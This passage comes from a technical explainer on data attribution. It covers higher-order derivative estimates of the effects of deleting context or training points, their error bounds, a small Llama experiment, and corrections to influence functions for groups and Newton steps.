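$$\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r},$$

where the left side is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The function $\alpha$ may be infinite for some $B$, but the guarantee of Liaw and colleagues needs $\alpha(4)$ to be finite. The arrays must then shrink at least as fast as $1/4^r$, up to a constant factor. If they do, stopping after $N$ terms causes an error of at most $\alpha(4)/(3\cdot 4^N)$.

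For a single attention average with differing labels, $\alpha(4)$ is finite only if the square root of the sum of the squared attention shares is at most 1/4. No point can then have more than a quarter of the attention, and if all the shares are equal, there must be at least 16 points. The three-point learner fails this condition, with a value of 0.68. So in this simple case the guarantee excludes the dominant points, for which the first derivative is worst, and covers only points for which the first derivative already recovers at least 75% of the effect. To get around the restriction, one can delete the dominant points one at a time and apply the method to the others.

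### Random directions through the backward pass

The second-degree terms show how the estimate works. The procedure draws a random complex number $g_j$ for each point, with an average of zero and an average squared size of one. It then differentiates the gradient in the direction $g = (g_1, \dots, g_n)$. After a division by two, this gives the sum $\sum_j T^{(2)}_{ij} g_j$ for every point $i$. Multiplying by the complex conjugate $\bar g_i$ gives

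$$\bar g_i \sum_j T^{(2)}_{ij}\, g_j = |g_i|^2\, T^{(2)}_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i} T^{(2)}_{ij}\, \bar g_i\, g_j.$$

The factor $|g_i|^2$ averages one, and the products $\bar g_i g_j$ for different points average zero. The result therefore averages $T^{(2)}_{ii}$ over many directions, which is the number needed to estimate the effect of deleting point $i$. Interactions with other points add noise to this estimate but no bias.

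Complex numbers matter from the third degree on, where products such as $\bar g_i^2 g_j^2$ appear. The square of a random complex number can point in any direction, so it averages to zero, and so does the product. With real numbers, both squares would be positive and the product could not average to zero.

A single run computes the coefficients for all degrees up to a chosen limit. The program replaces each removal weight with $g_i z$, where $z$ is a symbol without a value, and computes with polynomials in $z$, dropping powers above the limit. For instance, putting $z$ into the attention formula with $p=0.6$ gives $0.4z + 0.24z^2 + 0.144z^3 + \cdots$. This is forward-mode differentiation, and for $N$ degrees it takes on the order of $N \log N$ times as much computation as an ordinary run.

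Gunn applies this technique to the computation of the output. Each direction gives one number per degree for the whole dataset, and the noise in every point's estimate depends on the size of the whole array. Liaw and colleagues apply it to the backward pass instead, which gives a separate number for each point and increases computation by only a constant factor. The noise for point $i$ then depends only on the entries of $T^{(r)}$ with first index $i$. The squares of all the entries have a bounded sum, so only a few points can have very noisy estimates.

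The full algorithm has four steps:

1. An ordinary forward and backward pass gives the prediction and the exact first derivatives.
2. Runs in $m$ random directions give estimates of the higher terms for every point. The program averages them after discarding a few of the largest and smallest, because rare extreme values would otherwise dominate.
3. The same runs show how noisy each point's estimate is. The program deletes the $K$ points with the noisiest estimates one at a time and records their exact effects.
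4. For every other point, it adds up the terms.

The third step also finds some points that a ranking by first derivative would miss, because it selects points by the size of their higher-order terms.

### An upper and a lower bound

If $\alpha(4)$ is finite, all the estimates are within $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$ of the true values with 99% probability after a number of model calls on the order of

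$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Each call is either one deletion or one run in a random direction. The formula does not include the context length $n$, whereas adapting Gunn's method directly would take on the order of $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ calls, ignoring smaller factors.

The constants are large, however. With the values that Liaw and colleagues use in their proof, an $\varepsilon$ of 1/16 and a success probability of 99% take about 19,500 calls. If the context has fewer points than that, the algorithm deletes each point in turn. A table of a million rows would need about 2% as many calls as deleting each row in turn, though each run in a random direction takes much longer than a forward pass. They chose the constants to make the proof work, so fewer calls may be enough in practice.

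The guarantee also limits the absolute error, while the effects shrink as the context grows. In a single attention average with equal shares, each effect shrinks as $1/n$, but for a fixed $\varepsilon$ the guaranteed error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. To keep the error smaller than the effects, the number of calls would have to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. With equal shares, the first derivative alone is accurate to one part in $n$. The higher terms are most useful when many points have moderately large shares.

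Liaw and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. The algorithm may choose any removal weights and any direction for each query, but it has no access to the model's internals. Each query returns the output, its gradient and the gradient's derivatives in that direction. The proof uses outputs of the form $w^\top A w$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix. Deleting point $i$ gives the diagonal entry $A_{ii}$, but each query reveals only the products of $A$ with two vectors. After too few such products, a random matrix still has at least one diagonal entry that no algorithm can estimate accurately. The bound does not exclude faster algorithms that use the internal structure of a particular model. AttriBoT, for example, saves computation by reusing stored keys and values.

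### Twelve passages

The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. The prompt contained 12 short passages, and the question was what colour a certain ceramic coating turns when heated. Only passage 7 contained the answer; the others covered subjects such as fishing, bakeries and train timetables. Liaw and colleagues gave all the tokens in a passage the same removal weight and measured the log-probability of one fixed response.

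Deleting passage 7 on its own reduced the log-probability more than deleting any other passage. They then kept passage 7 in the prompt and estimated the effects of the other 11. They ran 128 trials with 8 random directions each, using derivatives up to the fourth. The estimates varied less from trial to trial than those from a run like Gunn's with the same number of directions. The algorithm's own measure of noise tracked the actual variation and stayed above it for the four passages they plotted.

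The estimated sizes of the arrays decreased over all four degrees. This is consistent with stability but doesn't establish it, because the stability condition covers every degree. The researchers also checked the condition only with passage 7, which mattered most, always present. The experiment therefore doesn't show that higher derivatives can estimate that passage's effect. The other passages were irrelevant to the question.

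Liaw and colleagues call the experiment extremely minimal and a proof of concept, and note that deleting each of the 12 passages may be faster. Eight forward and backward passes with four degrees of derivatives certainly take more computation than the 12 forward passes needed for deletion. A more demanding test would use a long context in which several passages contribute to the answer.

### Deleting training data

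Gunn wanted to answer questions about training data that arise only after training. For example, after a model generates a picture, an artist might ask how likely that picture would have been if the training data had contained none of the artist's work. MAGIC needs the query before it starts its backward pass through training. Gunn's method runs all of training on polynomials in several random directions and stores the resulting models. It can later combine them to predict any output after deleting any small set of examples. The method uses forward-mode differentiation because, without a query, there is no single number to start a backward pass from.

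For a given level of stability, computation and storage are on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ times those of ordinary training, ignoring logarithmic factors. The condition becomes stricter as more examples are deleted. Deleting $d$ examples requires $\alpha(4\sqrt d)$ to be finite, so for 18 examples the arrays must eventually shrink about 17-fold with each degree.

Gunn tested this on microgpt, a very small language model, trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names. The estimated sizes of the arrays, measured up to degree 100, fell faster than exponentially as the degree increased. To make training smoother, Gunn had replaced the model's activation function and increased a constant in the Adam optimiser, so the result may not hold for standard settings.

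The test deleted all 18 names containing the letter x and predicted the model's loss on the name "max". Higher-order approximations were clearly better than the linear one, both with exact derivatives and with estimates from 500 random directions. Using 500 directions takes at least as much computation as 500 training runs, while retraining once without the 18 names would give the loss directly. The method therefore saves time only when predicting the effects of a great many different deletions. Gunn describes the experiments as a minimal proof of concept.

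Gunn objects to linear scores mainly because more computation can't reduce their error. Linear scores may work for random deletions, as in MAGIC's tests, but many practical questions are about removing closely related examples, such as one artist's pictures or all names with an x.

### Groups of points

Scores can be inaccurate for a group even when they are accurate for each member. In a single attention average, a group whose members are gradually removed together behaves like one point with the group's total share of attention. Suppose 100 loans that defaulted each have 0.6% of the attention, and the rest were repaid. The predicted risk is 60%. Each defaulted loan's first-order score is 99.4% of its own deletion effect, but the 100 scores add up to only 24 percentage points, while deleting all 100 loans lowers the prediction by 60 points.

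Exact leave-one-out effects also add up to only 24 points, because leave-one-out gives too little credit to duplicates. The missing 36 points come from interactions between the loans.

Influence functions have the same problem. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared the summed scores of many groups of training data with the actual effects of retraining without each group. The sums correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects, even when the sums were much too large or too small. They showed that this correlation isn't guaranteed, but did not explain why it occurred so often.

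A second-order term can include the interactions. In Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, the estimated rise in the query's loss after removing a group $S$ is

$$\nabla f^\top \delta_S + \tfrac12\, \delta_S^\top H_f\, \delta_S,$$

where $\delta_S$ is the sum of the weight changes that influence functions predict for the group's members, and $H_f$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. Multiplying out the second term gives one product for each pair of examples. The product is positive when deleting the two examples moves the model in similar directions and negative when the movements oppose each other.

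For example, suppose a model has one weight, the query's loss is half the squared error, and the current error is 0.1. Deleting either of two similar examples increases the error by 0.2. Deleting both raises the error to 0.5 and the loss by 0.12, which the formula predicts exactly. The first-order estimate of this loss increase is 0.04, and the true increases from deleting each example alone add up to 0.08.

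For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues proved that two similar examples overlap if their labels agree and complement each other if their labels differ. This fits the familiar idea that a model learns more from cases on both sides of a boundary than from more copies of the same case. On six combinations of dataset and model, the formula ranked the effects of removing groups substantially better than summed scores did. Heo and colleagues also used the formula to choose data for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, penalising candidates similar to those already chosen. This selection method beat the competing methods on five of seven tasks, in a setting where ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection.

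The formula still uses first-order estimates of how the weights change. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) correct those estimates instead in *Groups Don't Move as One*. They note that a total near zero can mean either that no member of a group matters or that large effects cancel. If one loan raises an applicant's risk by five points and another lowers it by five, the sum is zero, just as it would be for two irrelevant loans. The first-order estimates tended to be less accurate when the members' scores were more spread out.

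Their method divides the group into clusters of data points with similar effects and adjusts the weight of each cluster's contribution to account for the curvature that disappears with the deleted data. This predicted changes in loss better than plain sums did. The predictions were tested against a modified training problem that penalises large changes in the model's weights and outputs, so the results don't show how well the method predicts retraining.

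### Adding up the whole series

For some models, a short formula accounts for all the higher derivatives at once. In ridge regression, when a row with leverage $h$ is removed, the first $N$ derivatives recover a share $1-h^N$ of the change in the coefficients. This matches the result for the attention learner, with $h$ in place of $p$. The first derivative alone recovers a share $1-h$, so dividing the first-order estimate by $1-h$ gives the full change.

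Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply this correction to other trained models. For logistic regression, the leverage of a row $x_i$ with predicted probability $\hat y_i$ is

$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i.$$

Dividing the row's influence by $1-h_i$ gives the result of one Newton step from the trained weights towards the best weights for the remaining data. Unlike an influence function, a Newton step uses the Hessian of the remaining data, so it accounts for the curvature lost by deleting the row. For squared error, one step reaches those best weights exactly.

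The effect of deleting a group can be estimated by adding up its members' corrected scores. The tests used logistic regressions for images, emails and sounds, and deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The corrected sums were nearly always close to the results of refitting, while ordinary influence scores were usually too small. The correction mattered most when the model had many weights relative to the number of data points.

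The leverages also suggest an answer to the question Koh and colleagues left open. If most points have a similar leverage, the correction multiplies all the scores by about the same number, so the uncorrected scores are too small but in the right order. When the leverages differ, the order can be wrong too. On a dataset of cat and dog images, ordinary influence misranked groups selected in different ways, but the corrected scores remained accurate.

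The correction treats each point separately, so it doesn't solve the problem of the 100 similar loans. The theorem behind it assumes that different data points affect the model in nearly unrelated directions, which excludes groups of near-duplicates. A full Newton step for the whole group includes the interactions between its points, but it needs a new inverse Hessian for every group.

A later paper examines when this extra computation is worthwhile. In Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, the theory no longer assumes that the loss is strongly curved everywhere, which is false for ordinary logistic regression. It is enough that the loss is well behaved near the end of the Newton step. For logistic regression on random Gaussian data with $n$ points and $d$ weights, they derived how the average error grows when one deletes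 $k$ random points. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error of the Newton step and its distance from the influence estimate are

$$\frac{kd}{n^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}.$$

The second is larger than the first by a factor of $\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k}$. For one deleted point and a model with 100 weights, this is about 10, so nearly all of the influence function's error comes from using the old Hessian. If someone chooses the deleted points to maximize the error, the Newton step loses this advantage once $k$ is about as large as $d$.

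For random deletions of $k$ out of $n$ points, Rubinstein and Hopkins make the summed scores about as accurate as the full Newton step by multiplying the corrected sum by $n/(n-k)$. This works because deleting a random fraction of the data reduces the curvature by about that fraction in every direction. The same factor applies to the attention learner when all $n$ points have equal shares. A group of $k$ points then has a total share of $k/n$, and dividing its summed first-order scores by $1-k/n$ gives the exact effect of deleting it.

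In tests on artificial data and film reviews, the adjusted scores and the full Newton step were much more accurate than the other two methods, especially for large deletions. The theory covers only convex losses, and its error rates assume that $k$ and $d$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For an in-context learner, these formulas apply only to a surrogate with fixed representations, such as TICDA's ridge regression.
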